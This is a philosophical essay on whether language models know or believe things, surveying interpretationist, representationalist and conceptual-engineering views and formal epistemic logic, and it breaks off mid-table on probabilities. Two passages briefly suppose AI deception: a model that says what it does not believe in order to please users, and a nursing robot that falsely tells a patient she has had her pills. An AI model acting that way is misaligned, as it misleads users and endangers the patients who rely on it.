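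*Representationalists* such as Jerry Fodor think that a belief requires an internal state that represents what the person believes and helps cause what she does, not just a pattern in behaviour. Dennett once heard a programmer say that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The program contained no such rule, and the tendency came from the way its other rules worked together. Dennett still considered the remark true and useful, whereas a representationalist would say that the program had a habit but no such belief.

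Behaviour alone does not seem to be enough for knowledge. Millière and Buckner recall Ned Block's imaginary machine Blockhead, which holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a giant table of possible exchanges. We could predict its replies from the intentional stance, yet few people would say that it knows what it is talking about. The example suggests that whether a system knows something depends partly on how it produces its answers. It does not show that chatbots are like Blockhead, because, as Millière and Buckner point out, language models produce text that was not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

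### Representations and dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein therefore look at both the inside of language models and what they do. They begin with representation and collect five conditions from philosophical theories of it. Take a state that supposedly represents that Paris is in France:

- It has to carry information about where Paris is.
- It has to help cause what the model writes.
- It has to take part in something like ordinary reasoning, for example by leading to the conclusion that Paris is in Europe.
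- It has to belong to a system whose structure mirrors the world, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground.
- It has to result from a process that selected it for its role.

For animals, natural selection meets the last condition. Toads have visual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects because such states helped their ancestors catch flies. Training also keeps what works, though it adjusts a network's weights deliberately rather than by random mutation. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference does not matter. They cite experiments in which researchers read information from a network's internal states and then altered those states to see whether the output changed. They conclude that language models satisfy all five conditions, though they acknowledge some contrary results.

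They also think that a system can represent things it has never encountered. A falling barometer represents a coming storm, even though the storm does not cause the reading. A drop in air pressure causes both. Similarly, cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the network. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that representing something requires direct contact with it. It is a weaker reply to Bender and Koller, whose argument is about how a system could learn which things words stand for.

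A machine may represent that Paris is in France without believing it. On most theories, beliefs combine with desires to produce action. Robert Stalnaker, for instance, defined believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. Programs that write software seem to act in this way. They break a task into steps, edit several files, run the tests, and change their plans when the tests fail. It is natural to say that such a program believes the fault is in a certain file and wants to fix it.

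Goldstein and Levinstein hesitate for several reasons. The user supplies the program's goal, and the program may start each session with no memory of the last. Pretraining, later training and the user's instructions all affect what it does, and may produce a patchwork of tendencies rather than a coherent set of desires. The two worry most about instability, since slightly rewording a question can change a model's answer. Someone who says that a shop is open when we ask politely and shut when we ask bluntly does not seem to have a settled belief about it.

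They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. That could be right, but "ChatGPT knows that the shop is shut" would then describe only one conversation, and a user could not rely on it in the next. The other is that the model has a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and that its answers vary because it sometimes says what it does not believe. Without independent evidence of what the model believes, we could use this reply to explain away any inconsistency as a lie.

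Another difficulty is Grace Helton's argument that someone has a belief only if she can change it in response to strong evidence against it. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model can still take in a correction during a conversation, because the correction changes its temporary internal activity. But if only that activity qualifies as belief, the model has beliefs about Paris only while it is processing text about Paris, whereas people believe many things they are not thinking about. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have representations but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires.

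### Starting from what chatbots do

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, are much less cautious. They start with simple observations, for example that ChatGPT understands and answers a question about the capital of France. We don't need a theory of the mind, or a look inside someone's head, to see that she has answered a question, and they think the same is true of a chatbot. They then argue that mental states come in networks. Answering a question involves understanding it, having beliefs about the subject and intending to reply, so evidence that ChatGPT answers is also evidence that it has these other states. They say the argument does not presuppose functionalism.

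An objector can dispute the first step by saying that we observe only text that *would* be an answer if a person had written it, just as a recorded voice on a telephone line "answers" a call. Cappelen and Dever reject the view that we are speaking loosely or pretending when we say that a chatbot answers. They are right that people often mean this literally. But people can mean something literally and be wrong, and the objector's question is whether they are wrong about chatbots.

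She might also argue that chatbots know nothing because knowledge requires justification and they have none. Cappelen and Dever reply that language models do have evidence that justifies their beliefs. This is most plausible when a chatbot looks something up. If it reads on a shop's website that the shop closes on Sundays, and would have answered differently had the page been different, it has something that looks like evidence and responds to it. It is harder to say what evidence it has for something it picked up in training, especially as it may invent a source when asked for one. But most people can't remember how they learned that Vienna is the capital of Austria, and we rarely conclude that they don't know it. The reply will not satisfy a follower of Sellars, who thinks that knowing something requires being able to stand by the claim as well as having evidence for it.

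Cappelen and Dever also reverse arguments of this kind. They argue that if knowing requires justification and ChatGPT knows things, it has justification. This reasoning is valid, but it will persuade only people who are already more confident that ChatGPT knows things than that it lacks justification.

### Whether training or mistakes can debunk the appearance

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend a position between these two. They begin with Stevan Harnad's example of a lifelong pen-pal. We would infer that she had a mind without ever seeing her, and Harnad thinks it would be arbitrary to drop that conclusion just because she turned out to be a machine. Grzankowski and colleagues infer that we should ascribe mental states to something that appears to have them unless we find a reason not to. They then examine two kinds of argument meant to provide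 such a reason.

*Etiological* arguments appeal to how a model came about or how it works. The most familiar is that a chatbot cannot know anything because it only predicts the next word. Cappelen and Dever call this an instance of the "Just an X" fallacy. It is like inferring that Michael Jordan is just a basketball player because he is one, or that a van Gogh is just pigment in oil. The version that starts from a model's training is called the redescription fallacy.

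Grzankowski and colleagues explain that the argument works only if describing a machine as predicting competes with describing it as knowing, so that accepting one description means rejecting the other. Usually the two descriptions are compatible. We can explain why a student put up her hand by describing her neurons or by saying that she wanted to ask a question, and both explanations can be correct. "Predicting the next word" is also a very general description. Finishing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" counts as prediction, but it is also an exercise in logic.

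Where two explanations do compete, the one without mental states would also have to be *better*. It is simpler but not very informative. A model multiplies matrices whether its answer is right, wrong or nonsense, so the multiplication gives us no idea which to expect. Saying that the model knows where Burundi is gives us expectations that we can check.

Training is still relevant. Millière and Buckner note that mathematicians can prove that a transformer cannot solve some problems unless developers change its architecture or the way they use it. They also describe a more careful sceptic, who thinks that models succeed only on tasks sufficiently like their training examples. Her claim avoids the redescription fallacy because it is about the trained network and experiments could test it. Grzankowski and colleagues themselves accept that training explains why a model might describe feeling pain,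 since people have written a lot about their pain. Training seems to explain why a chatbot writes "I know" in the same way, so we should give more weight to whether it gets things right than to whether it says it knows.

*Robustness* arguments treat a model's mistakes as evidence that it has only memorised answers. If a student does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other people's, the tutor should suspect that she memorised the answers. We might suspect the same of a language model that solves a puzzle but fails when someone changes a detail. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure can have other causes. Models became notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as separate letters, so the mistake may come from how they take in the word rather than from poor reasoning.

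People make strange mistakes too. After studying a list that includes "bed", "rest" and "dream", many confidently remember seeing "sleep", which was not on it. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they often say two, although the ark was Noah's. Language models made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a surgeon cannot operate on a boy because he is her son. When the riddle was changed to say that the boy's mother had died, they still answered that the surgeon was his mother. An isolated failure like this should not settle whether models can reason, since we do not conclude from the ark question that people cannot.

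This is convincing about isolated failures, but it could be used to excuse any mistake. If we explain away every mistake, we can no longer predict what a model will do from the fact that it knows something, and the defenders lose the advantage they claimed over describing the model in terms of matrices. The explanation for "strawberry" is a good one because we can test it separately, for example by giving the model the letters with spaces between them.

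Grzankowski and colleagues end with what they call *modest inflationism*. They treat our habit of ascribing mental states to chatbots as evidence that chatbots have them, though further research could overturn it. They think this evidence deserves some weight for knowledge, beliefs and desires, which can plausibly be defined in undemanding ways, and less for consciousness, which seems to demand more. Fodor, for example, defines a belief as an internal state that represents something as being so and has the usual causes and effects of a belief. Grzankowski and colleagues call this an "F-belief" and argue that it would be a genuine mental state even if human belief involves more. An objector could agree that chatbots have F-beliefs and still deny that they believe or know anything in the ordinary sense. For Grzankowski and colleagues, she would be withholding the word "belief" from a simpler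 but related mental state, much as someone might refuse to ascribe beliefs to a dog.

### What psychologists learned from animals

For more than a century, psychologists have disagreed about how to describe animals. In 1894 C. Lloyd Morgan proposed the rule now known as *Morgan's canon*, that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will do. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in Berlin in the early 1900s, shows why the rule is attractive. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof, but he knew when to stop only because the people watching him unknowingly changed their posture when he reached the right number.

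The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that this kind of caution could produce the opposite mistake of refusing to recognise human-like traits in other animals, which he called *anthropodenial*. He thought that if chimpanzees and people both embrace after a fight, it is simpler to suppose that closely related species do so for similar reasons than to invent a separate explanation for the chimpanzees.

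De Waal's argument does not transfer easily to chatbots, which share no ancestors with us. They resemble us largely because developers trained them on what people wrote. A chatbot might be like Clever Hans on a much larger scale, picking up cues to the right answer that its questioners give without noticing. Testers can check this by removing the cues, as the psychologist Oskar Pfungst did with Hans.

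Cameron Buckner's argument about animals applies better to machines. He argued that researchers often compare animals with an idealised human, a mistake he called *anthropofabulation*. A researcher might say that a chimpanzee merely follows another's gaze and doesn't understand what the other can see, without asking how often people do the same. A similar question applies to Quattrociocchi and colleagues' list of differences. They contrast language models with people who use causal models and withhold judgement when uncertain, but plenty of people confuse correlation with causation and give confident opinions about things they have never looked into.

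People can hold a model to an unfair standard even when it performs as well as a person. Grzankowski and colleagues cite Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, who object to assuming that a model's way of solving a problem cannot be general if it differs from ours. Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens with perfect memories who decide that humans have no minds because we cannot recall everything that happened 742 days ago. The aliens' test is plainly unfair, but they would still need another test of whether we have minds, just as we need one for machines.

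### Believing too easily

A test that avoids favouring humans may be too easy to pass. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that Roomba robot vacuum cleaners may satisfy some of their conditions to some degree, although they think that language models satisfy them to a higher degree. Dennett considered an even weaker candidate, a lectern that might be said to believe it is at the centre of the civilised world and to want to stay there. Using the intentional stance, we would correctly predict that the lectern will not move. He excluded it because attributing beliefs to it doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict.

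His reply deals with the lectern but raises a problem about the thermostat. The child with the candle gains something by thinking of the thermostat as having beliefs, while an engineer who understands its wiring gains nothing. Whether it has a belief should not depend on who is looking at it. An interpretationist can say that belief comes in degrees and that the thermostat has hardly any, but must then accept that, for many machines, "Does it know?" has no yes-or-no answer.

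The other drawback is that a useful description can be false. Sailors can navigate by treating the stars as fixed to a sphere that turns around the Earth, but there is no such sphere. McCarthy tried to explain how talk of beliefs could be true as well as useful by comparing it to an argument between two ski instructors. One says a skier would not have fallen if he had bent his knees, and the other blames the way he distributed his weight. They watch a film and agree the first was right. McCarthy thought their shared theory of skiing makes the claim definitely true or false, even though the theory is only approximate. A theory of beliefs and goals could do the same for claims about what a machine believes.

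But the sailors can also check which of them was right about where a star would rise, even though the sphere does not exist. Someone who wants to show that a machine's beliefs are more than a convenience therefore has a reason to look for internal states that explain why the predictions succeed, as Goldstein and Levinstein do. Interpretationists will say that this asks for more than we ask of each other, since nobody inspects a friend's brain before saying that she knows the way home.

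## The case for adjusted concepts of machine knowledge

Some philosophers propose a new standard for knowing or believing something, instead of arguing about whether machines meet the existing one. In this method, called *conceptual engineering*, they ask which concept would best serve a particular purpose and define that, rather than asking what people already mean by a word.

Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* gives an example of why a new concept might be worth having. Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Jordan acts, feels and reasons about dungarees exactly as Trina does but has a very different internal architecture, so we decide to say that Jordan merely "schmelieves" it. Schwitzgebel argues that we would soon want a third word for what the two have in common. That word would be the most useful of the three, because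 we could use it to predict that neither would want plaid dungarees as a gift. A chatbot is a harder case than Jordan because it may share only some of Trina's reactions, and we would have to decide which ones the new concept should cover.

### Information that can guide action

In January 2026, the philosopher L. A. Paul proposed a very broad concept of knowledge as information that can guide action. Her taxonomy of knowers runs from worms to people. On this definition, a worm that turns back from dry soil could know something about the soil, although it can't justify anything. Paul therefore avoids the trouble that followers of Sellars have explaining how infants and animals can know things.

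Much depends on whose action the information has to guide. If guiding someone else's action is enough, a map knows the way home, because its information can guide a walker. If the information has to guide the knower's own action, a chatbot that only answers questions is a borderline case, and a program that reads an error message and then edits the right file is a much clearer case of knowing.

Paul calls what language models have *instrumental knowledge*, the reliable success at tasks that Goddu and colleagues refused to call knowledge. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) contrast it with people's "worldly" knowledge, which draws on structured models of things and their causes. For example, someone who has walked around a garden can usually work out another way to the pond when a bridge is closed.

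Yildirim and Paul think that language models might recover some worldly knowledge too. How much they recover would depend on a trade-off between the resources needed to build a model of the world and the demands of the task. A network could correct the spelling in a garden's guidebook without a model of where the paths lead. If it had to answer thousands of different questions about routes, building something like a map might take fewer resources than memorising all the answers.

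This distinction lets Yildirim and Paul answer the objection from Goddu and colleagues that tools know nothing because they have no tasks of their own. Instrumental knowledge requires only the ability to do a task, whoever set it. The answer works for instrumental knowledge, but it partly turns the dispute into one about whether such an ability counts as knowledge. It does not settle the more substantial disagreement about whether a system could get worldly knowledge from prediction.

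### Whether reliable answers are enough

Suppose a chatbot tells a tourist that Koraku-en, a Japanese garden that Paul uses as an example, is in Okayama. If we model instrumental knowledge on the traditional analysis of knowledge, we need truth and substitutes for belief and justification. We could require that the chatbot is disposed to say that the garden is in Okayama, that the garden is there, and that the answer comes from a reliable ability rather than luck. The tourist could test this ability by asking again in Japanese, or by asking about Koishikawa Korakuen, a garden in Tokyo with a similar name. A chatbot that placed both gardens in Okayama would have got the first one right partly by luck.

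The substitute for belief is the most doubtful of the three. Paul's notion of *instrumental belief* also relies on what a system says, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that a chatbot literally says anything, because they think its outputs have no meaning. We could avoid this objection by appealing to how a competent reader would interpret the text. The chatbot would then instrumentally believe that the garden is in Okayama if it reliably produced text that such a reader would interpret as saying so.

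But a signpost also gives every visitor the same correct information, and nobody thinks that the signpost believes it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes the more general point that carrying information is not enough for belief. Even representing something is not enough, because beliefs are subject to particular standards of correctness. If you imagine Koraku-en covered in snow on a warm day, you represent it that way without making a mistake, but you would be mistaken to believe it. We can't tell from reliable output which kind of state produced it.

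Paul could accept this, since she is not claiming that instrumental belief is the ordinary kind. She separates the two partly because she holds that language models lack world models and a functional command of language. The point about functional command relies on a distinction that Kyle Mahowald and colleagues drew in 2024. *Formal* competence is a grasp of the rules and patterns of a language, while *functional* competence is the ability to use the language in the world, which also takes reasoning and knowledge of the situation.

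The denial of functional competence now looks too strong. Shanahan (2025) describes chatbots as highly proficient language users that summarise papers, write emails and generate code, and says that weaknesses such as patchy reasoning and fabricated information are becoming less pronounced. Language models can also pass short, controlled Turing tests, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Short exchanges may be too easy a test, and Freire and colleagues note that accuracy can decline in long conversations. This suggests that the models' functional competence is uneven, not that they lack it. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, argue that the models can help to answer basic questions about the structure and learning of language. Their argument mainly supports formal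 competence, which Paul does not dispute.

It is harder to say whether language models have world models, because a network might have one for some subjects and not for others. The experiments that Goldstein and Levinstein cite are evidence against the claim that no language model has a world model. They do not show that a chatbot has a usable map of Koraku-en. We would have to test that separately, for instance by asking it for a new route if a bridge were closed. Yildirim and Paul's trade-off fits this possible variation between subjects better than a flat denial does. It also means that "instrumental" may correctly describe what a model knows about one garden but not what it knows about another.

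### Beliefs with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel's proposal is more detailed about what a machine has to do. He thinks having a belief is like having a personality trait. An extravert is someone disposed to act, feel and think in certain ways, and it doesn't matter what in her brain makes her so. Believing that dungarees are hideous likewise means being disposed to refuse to wear them, feel revolted by them, think less of a friend's taste when she buys a pair, and so on.

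Some of these dispositions involve conscious experience, and nobody has established that machines have any. Schwitzgebel therefore defines *belief\**, pronounced with the asterisk if you have the patience, which leaves the conscious part out. Roughly, a language model believes\* that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table if:

- it consistently says so when someone asks;
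- it often says so, or says things that fit, when the fact bears on something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies it, claims not to know it, or denies what plainly follows from it;
- it commonly draws further conclusions from it when they matter to what it is about to write;
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless someone presents new evidence against the claim.

When Schwitzgebel put the question to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025, it answered iron. It then worked out that the element must have atomic number 27, said that this was iron, listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 kept changing its answer on whether waffles are better than eggs. Schwitzgebel concluded that the models of the time did not generally meet his conditions, though they did much better with common knowledge such as the capital of France. Developers have since replaced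 both models, so these failures are weak evidence about current ones, but anyone can repeat the test.

The conditions are useful because each can be checked. They rule out the signpost, which draws no conclusions, and the last addresses Goldstein and Levinstein's worry about answers that change with the wording. They are also vague, which Schwitzgebel regards as an advantage, since people are inconsistent too. He recommends ascribing a belief\* whenever doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand. A quiz player and a pharmacist could then reasonably disagree about whether the same chatbot believes\* something about a drug. That seems acceptable as long as each knows what the other needs the answer for.

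### Quasi-beliefs and role play

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses a different marker, the prefix "quasi-", and describes chatbots as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Roughly, a system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Interpretationists make the disputed claim that passing this test amounts to believing, but Chalmers leaves open whether it does. In the abstract of a May 2026 lecture, he wrote that chatbots are "at least" quasi-agents.

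He attributes the quasi-beliefs to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. He compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have separate memories for work and for the rest of their lives. If you tell a chatbot in one conversation that your shop has moved, the entity in your next conversation may have no quasi-belief about it. Shanahan also declines to attribute beliefs to the bare network. He points out that a language model, in the strict sense, is a function that does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, and he thinks it misleading to say that something so passive has beliefs.

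Some readers are bothered by how easily a system can acquire quasi-beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, gives the example of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned people's statements back into questions. ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user, yet the difference between ELIZA and a current model does not feel like a matter of degree. Congdon thinks we will eventually have to decide whether quasi-beliefs are actual beliefs.

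Chalmers could answer that ELIZA becomes much harder to interpret as a believer as a conversation goes on. Cappelen and Dever similarly observe that the impression of talking to an agent soon wears off with ELIZA but not with current models. Freire and colleagues reply that a more lasting impression could simply be a stronger illusion. Their reply doesn't threaten the claim that chatbots have quasi-beliefs, which needs only a successful interpretation, but it is a problem for anyone who then infers that chatbots have beliefs.

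Shanahan's idea of role play is another way to keep the ordinary words while limiting what they commit us to. We say that the *character* knows where the bookshop is, and that the model is playing the character. He adds that the model may be playing a distribution of characters at once, which would explain why the bookshop's street changes with every attempt. Each possible character may name a street, and the random draw picks one of the characters, so no single character need be unsure of the address.

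This explains the inconsistency well, but it makes it less clear why anyone should trust the answers, since we don't normally plan a journey around what an actor says on stage. Mallory (2023) defends a related view, that people who find meaning in a chatbot's words are playing a game of make-believe and need not be deluded. He recognises that users must be able to apply claims from the game in their daily lives, and he compares chatbots to measuring devices and scientific models. A thermometer can show that you have a fever without knowing it. So the role-play view can account for what users learn, if the performance is reliable, while treating the character's own knowledge as fictional. Interpretationists may dispute that this knowledge is fictional, because a character played consistently enough might pass Dennett's test.

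### What a marked word lets us infer

Adding an asterisk or a prefix to "belief" may weaken the explanations we use the word to give. "The robot went to the drawer because it believed the pills were there" is an explanation because we know what else believers do. If we define belief\* as a disposition to go to the drawer, then by attributing belief\* to the robot we say only that it tends to go there.

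Schwitzgebel points out that dispositions can explain events, as when a glass breaks because it was fragile. The explanation is better when the disposition covers more than the event we want to explain. Suppose someone secretly moves the pills from the drawer where a nursing robot usually finds them. A robot with a rich enough belief\* will go to the old drawer, tell people that the pills are there, and ask who moved them when it finds the drawer empty. The belief\* connects several actions that we might otherwise explain separately. An instrumental belief that consisted only in giving a certain answer would explain much less, and least of all why the system gives that answer.

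People may also forget the marker, as Schwitzgebel expects, partly because it is hard to pronounce and partly because it spreads to other verbs. A robot that believes\* presumably also remembers\*, tells\* and says\*. He predicts that "belief" will gradually change its meaning, and that people who care about consciousness will need other words for it. He thinks this should suit the philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko, who holds that no deeper fact about what belief "really is" prevents us from revising the concept when that is useful.

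The change would not reach everyone at once, though. An engineer may say that the robot "knows" a patient is allergic to penicillin and mean only that it will repeat this when asked. A nurse may take her to mean that it will object if someone hands it amoxicillin, which is a kind of penicillin. We also can't assume that everyone already uses such words in a reduced sense. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argue that scientists who ascribe credences to language models mean it literally, so adding a marker would change those scientists' claims.

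Anyone who introduces a marked word therefore has to say which of the usual inferences it keeps. Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina have urged AI researchers to take care with "rich psychological terms". Freire and colleagues recommend describing systems capacity by capacity, and their term "agentic tool" is a good model because its limits are explicit. Calling a system an agentic tool does not imply that it has human-like intentions or motivations, or that it is morally responsible.

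Belief\* has limits of this kind for consciousness but not for responsibility. Suppose the nursing robot believes\* that the drawer is empty and tells the patient that she has had her pills. A human nurse who did this would be to blame in large part because she knew the drawer was empty. Under Schwitzgebel's conditions, the robot might count as having known\* this too, but the hospital would still have to work out who is responsible.

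## Formal theories of knowledge that apply to people and machines alike

A definition in logic or mathematics can specify exactly which inferences a word such as "know" supports. Logicians and philosophers have defined knowledge, degrees of confidence and good reasoning in this way, and most of their definitions mention neither brains nor silicon. We can try them out on a very simple device.

A sensor on the wall of a room reads either H, for hot, or C, for cold. The room is either hot or cold, and the sensor is either working or stuck at H, so there are four possible situations. The sensor reads C if the room is cold and the sensor is working, and H in the other three.

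### Knowing as ruling out possibilities

In 1962, the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka laid the foundations of modern *epistemic logic*, the logic of knowledge and belief. On his approach, someone knows something if it is true in every possible situation compatible with her information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear a yard but not see it. The yard has a hen that always clucks, and any dog there never barks. Zoe can't tell a yard with a hen and a dog from a yard with only a hen. Both have a hen, so she knows there is a hen, but not whether there is a dog.

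Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, gave a version of this definition for systems made of parts, which could be sensors, robots or people. Each part has an internal state. A part knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible state of the whole system and its surroundings in which that part has its current internal state.

When our sensor reads C, only one situation is possible, so the sensor knows that the room is cold. It also knows that it is working. When it reads H, three situations are possible, and the room is cold in one of them. The sensor therefore doesn't know that the room is hot, even if the room is hot and the sensor is working. It knows only that the room is hot or the sensor is stuck.

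This definition rules out knowing something by luck. A stuck sensor in a hot room gives the right reading, much as Gettier's thirsty traveller is right about the water, and we don't want to call either case knowledge. But the definition is so strict that the working sensor fails it too. If we applied it to people and counted every remote possibility of error, they would know almost nothing about the world.

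What the sensor knows therefore depends on which situations we count as possible. An engineer who is certain that the sensor can't stick will leave out two of them, and then the sensor does know that the room is hot when it reads H. If she thinks it might also stick at C, it never knows the temperature. We make the same choice about people, usually without saying so. We normally say that someone who has read a street sign knows which street she is in, because we ignore the possibility that a prankster has swapped the signs.

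*Reasoning About Knowledge*, a 1995 textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Vardi and Yoram Moses, gives the example of Fred, who refuses to consider the possibility that his son takes drugs. His son is drug-free in every situation that Fred considers possible, so Fred claims to "know" this, even if it is false. To stop this from counting as knowledge, we have to require that the actual situation is always among those Fred considers possible. The opening chapter, *Introduction and Overview*, says that there is no single right model of knowledge and recommends different models for different purposes.

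The same chapter explains a puzzle about people that the definition handles well. Two children, Alice and Bob, have muddy foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks each child whether they know if their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. He asks again, and both say yes. At first, Alice could not rule out being clean. But if she had been clean, Bob would have seen no mud and concluded from the announcement that he was muddy. Since he said no, she knows she is muddy, and Bob can reason the same way from her answer.

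A computer can solve such puzzles by listing the possible situations and crossing out those ruled out by each round of answers. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) uses such a program to mark language models' answers to puzzles about what people know, and tells each puzzle through seven different stories. A model that has only memorised the muddy children puzzle might do badly when the story changes. Solving the puzzle would show that a model can work out what the children know, which is different from the model itself meeting the definition of knowledge.

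Engineers use the definition too. Suppose one processor sends "Hello" to another over a line that may be down. If the message arrives, the receiver knows that the line is up, because it could not be in its current state otherwise. The sender does not know this, because its state is the same whether or not the message got through. If its next step is safe only when the line is up, the sender has to wait for a reply. Halpern and Moses (2000) say in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that this sort of reasoning is central to the informal arguments people use when designing rules for communication between computers.

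The definition also has consequences that are not obvious. Fagin and colleagues consider two robots that observe the weather, then exchange honest messages, and never forget anything. They ask whether the first robot could be unsure if it is raining, but know that *either* it is raining and the second robot knows it, *or* it is dry and the second robot doesn't know that it is dry.

Suppose it is dry. The second robot could then truthfully report that it doesn't know that it is raining, and the first could conclude that it is dry. But neither robot had this information before, and they can't discover the weather just by talking to each other, so it must be raining. Since the first robot's information settles this, it already knows that it is raining, which contradicts the assumption that it was unsure.

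Yet the processor that sent "Hello" is in the same position about whether the line is up. The state of the line, however, affects which messages arrive, whereas Fagin and colleagues assume that the weather does not. What a machine can know in this sense therefore depends on how it works, including whether it can forget. Someone who uses "know" in this way is making a claim that could be wrong.

### Knowledge ascribed from outside

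An objector can accept all of this and still say that the sensor knows nothing, because the engineer worked out what the reading implies and the sensor has no view of its own. Fagin and colleagues largely agree with the second point. They call their notion of knowledge "external", meant for the designer, and say that a machine can't answer questions based on it.

The definition also applies to things that nobody would normally call knowers. *Introduction and Overview* ascribes knowledge to wires, while admitting that this may seem strange. A tree would know roughly how old it is, because it could not have so many rings if it were much younger. People often talk in a similar way, as when someone says that her phone knows where she is. But we usually expect a person who knows something to be able to use it, and the tree doesn't do anything with its age.

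The gap is especially clear for knowledge about one's own knowledge. The external notion obeys the axioms of a logic called S5, in which anyone who doesn't know something knows that she doesn't know it. When the sensor reads H, there are three possible situations, and in each of them it doesn't know that the room is hot, so it counts as knowing that it doesn't know. This doesn't require the ability to notice one's own uncertainty, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues think language models lack. It means only that someone who saw the H could work out that it leaves the temperature open.

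People often fail to realise that they don't know something. *Epistemic logic* (2009) describes Hintikka's logic of knowledge as a version of S4, which does not include the axiom that an agent who doesn't know something knows that they don't know it. So people and machines may have different logics even within a common formal framework.

Fagin and colleagues distinguish their approach from an older one in AI, which ascribes knowledge according to what a machine has stored in its data structures. The older approach excludes the tree and requires something closer to the internal representations that Goldstein and Levinstein look for. Their external definition is better for a designer who wants to work out what information a machine's state carries, but she can't use it to determine whether the machine uses that information.

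### Knowing too much

Epistemic logic also has an awkward consequence called *logical omniscience*. If someone knows certain facts, she knows everything that follows from them, because whatever follows is true in every situation compatible with her information. Both she and the sensor also know every logical truth, whichever letter the sensor shows, because logical truths hold in every possible situation.

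The prime factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97 in every possible situation. If knowledge is defined as what holds in every situation a person considers possible, anyone who knows which number it is would automatically know its factors. This exaggeration matters more for much larger numbers, since some codes are safe only because nobody can factor them. As Halpern and Pucella point out in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, people who study security need to reason about code-breakers who can't factor such numbers, and who therefore can't be logically omniscient.

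Hintikka recognised early in his 1962 book that a person may know one thing and fail to see that it entails another. His first response was to call a denial of the second "indefensible" rather than "inconsistent". Calling it inconsistent would suggest, he thought, that someone who knows the axioms of a mathematical theory and denies a remote consequence of them is irrational or dishonest. Critics replied that this blames the claim for a limit of the person's reasoning. The new term also doesn't settle what such a person knows, which was the original difficulty.

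The simplest repair is to list the sentences she knows. If "8,051 is 83 times 97" isn't on the list, she doesn't know it. A list can fit any case, but only because someone has decided in advance what goes on it, so it doesn't explain why she knows some things and not others.

Another repair adds a requirement of *awareness*. Someone explicitly knows a fact if it is true in every situation compatible with her information and she is also aware of it. This works well for someone who has never thought about a possibility, but less well for arithmetic. Suppose a friend asks her whether 8,051 is 83 times 97. If being asked is enough to make her aware of the claim, she now explicitly knows that it is true, without multiplying anything. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) focuses on the formula that produces such results and proposes a more refined definition.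 We could also say that people are aware only of what they have worked out, but then we would need a theory of what they have worked out, which the definition of knowledge was supposed to provide.

Hintikka later suggested allowing *impossible worlds*. Someone who has not tried to factor 8,051 may treat a situation in which it is prime as a real possibility, because she hasn't noticed the contradiction. This is a natural way to describe being unsure about mathematics, but we have to say which impossible situations she takes seriously, and that is hard to do without already knowing which contradictions she would notice. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that both of Hintikka's responses fail.

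The most useful repair for comparing people with machines is *algorithmic knowledge*, in which a person or machine knows a claim if the procedure it uses to answer questions returns "yes" for that claim. A person with a pencil can factor 8,051 but not a number with hundreds of digits. Computers have limits of the same kind, though at different points. The definition also partly answers the objection that knowledge is ascribed from outside, because the system has to produce the answer itself. But a system whose procedure always returned "yes" would count as knowing everything, including falsehoods. Halpern and Pucella therefore single out *sound* procedures, which return "yes" only for claims that are true in every situation compatible with the system's information.

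*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes the problem as balancing how much a theory idealises against the logical abilities of those it describes. Neither people nor machines are logically omniscient, and *Introduction and Overview* says that we can't hope to build robots that are. I would conclude only that this shared limit gives no reason to say "know" of one and not the other, and that it counts against treating Hintikka's definition as a description of how either thinks.

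### Degrees of confidence

A reading of H is good evidence that the room is hot, even though it doesn't amount to knowledge on the strict definition. We can say how good the evidence is if we assume some probabilities. Suppose that, before anyone looks at the sensor, the probability that the room is hot is 0.5, and that the sensor has a 0.1 chance of being stuck, whatever the temperature.

| Room | Sensor | Reading | Probability |
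|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Working | H | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Hot | Stuck | H | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| Cold | Working | C | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Cold | Stuck | H | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |

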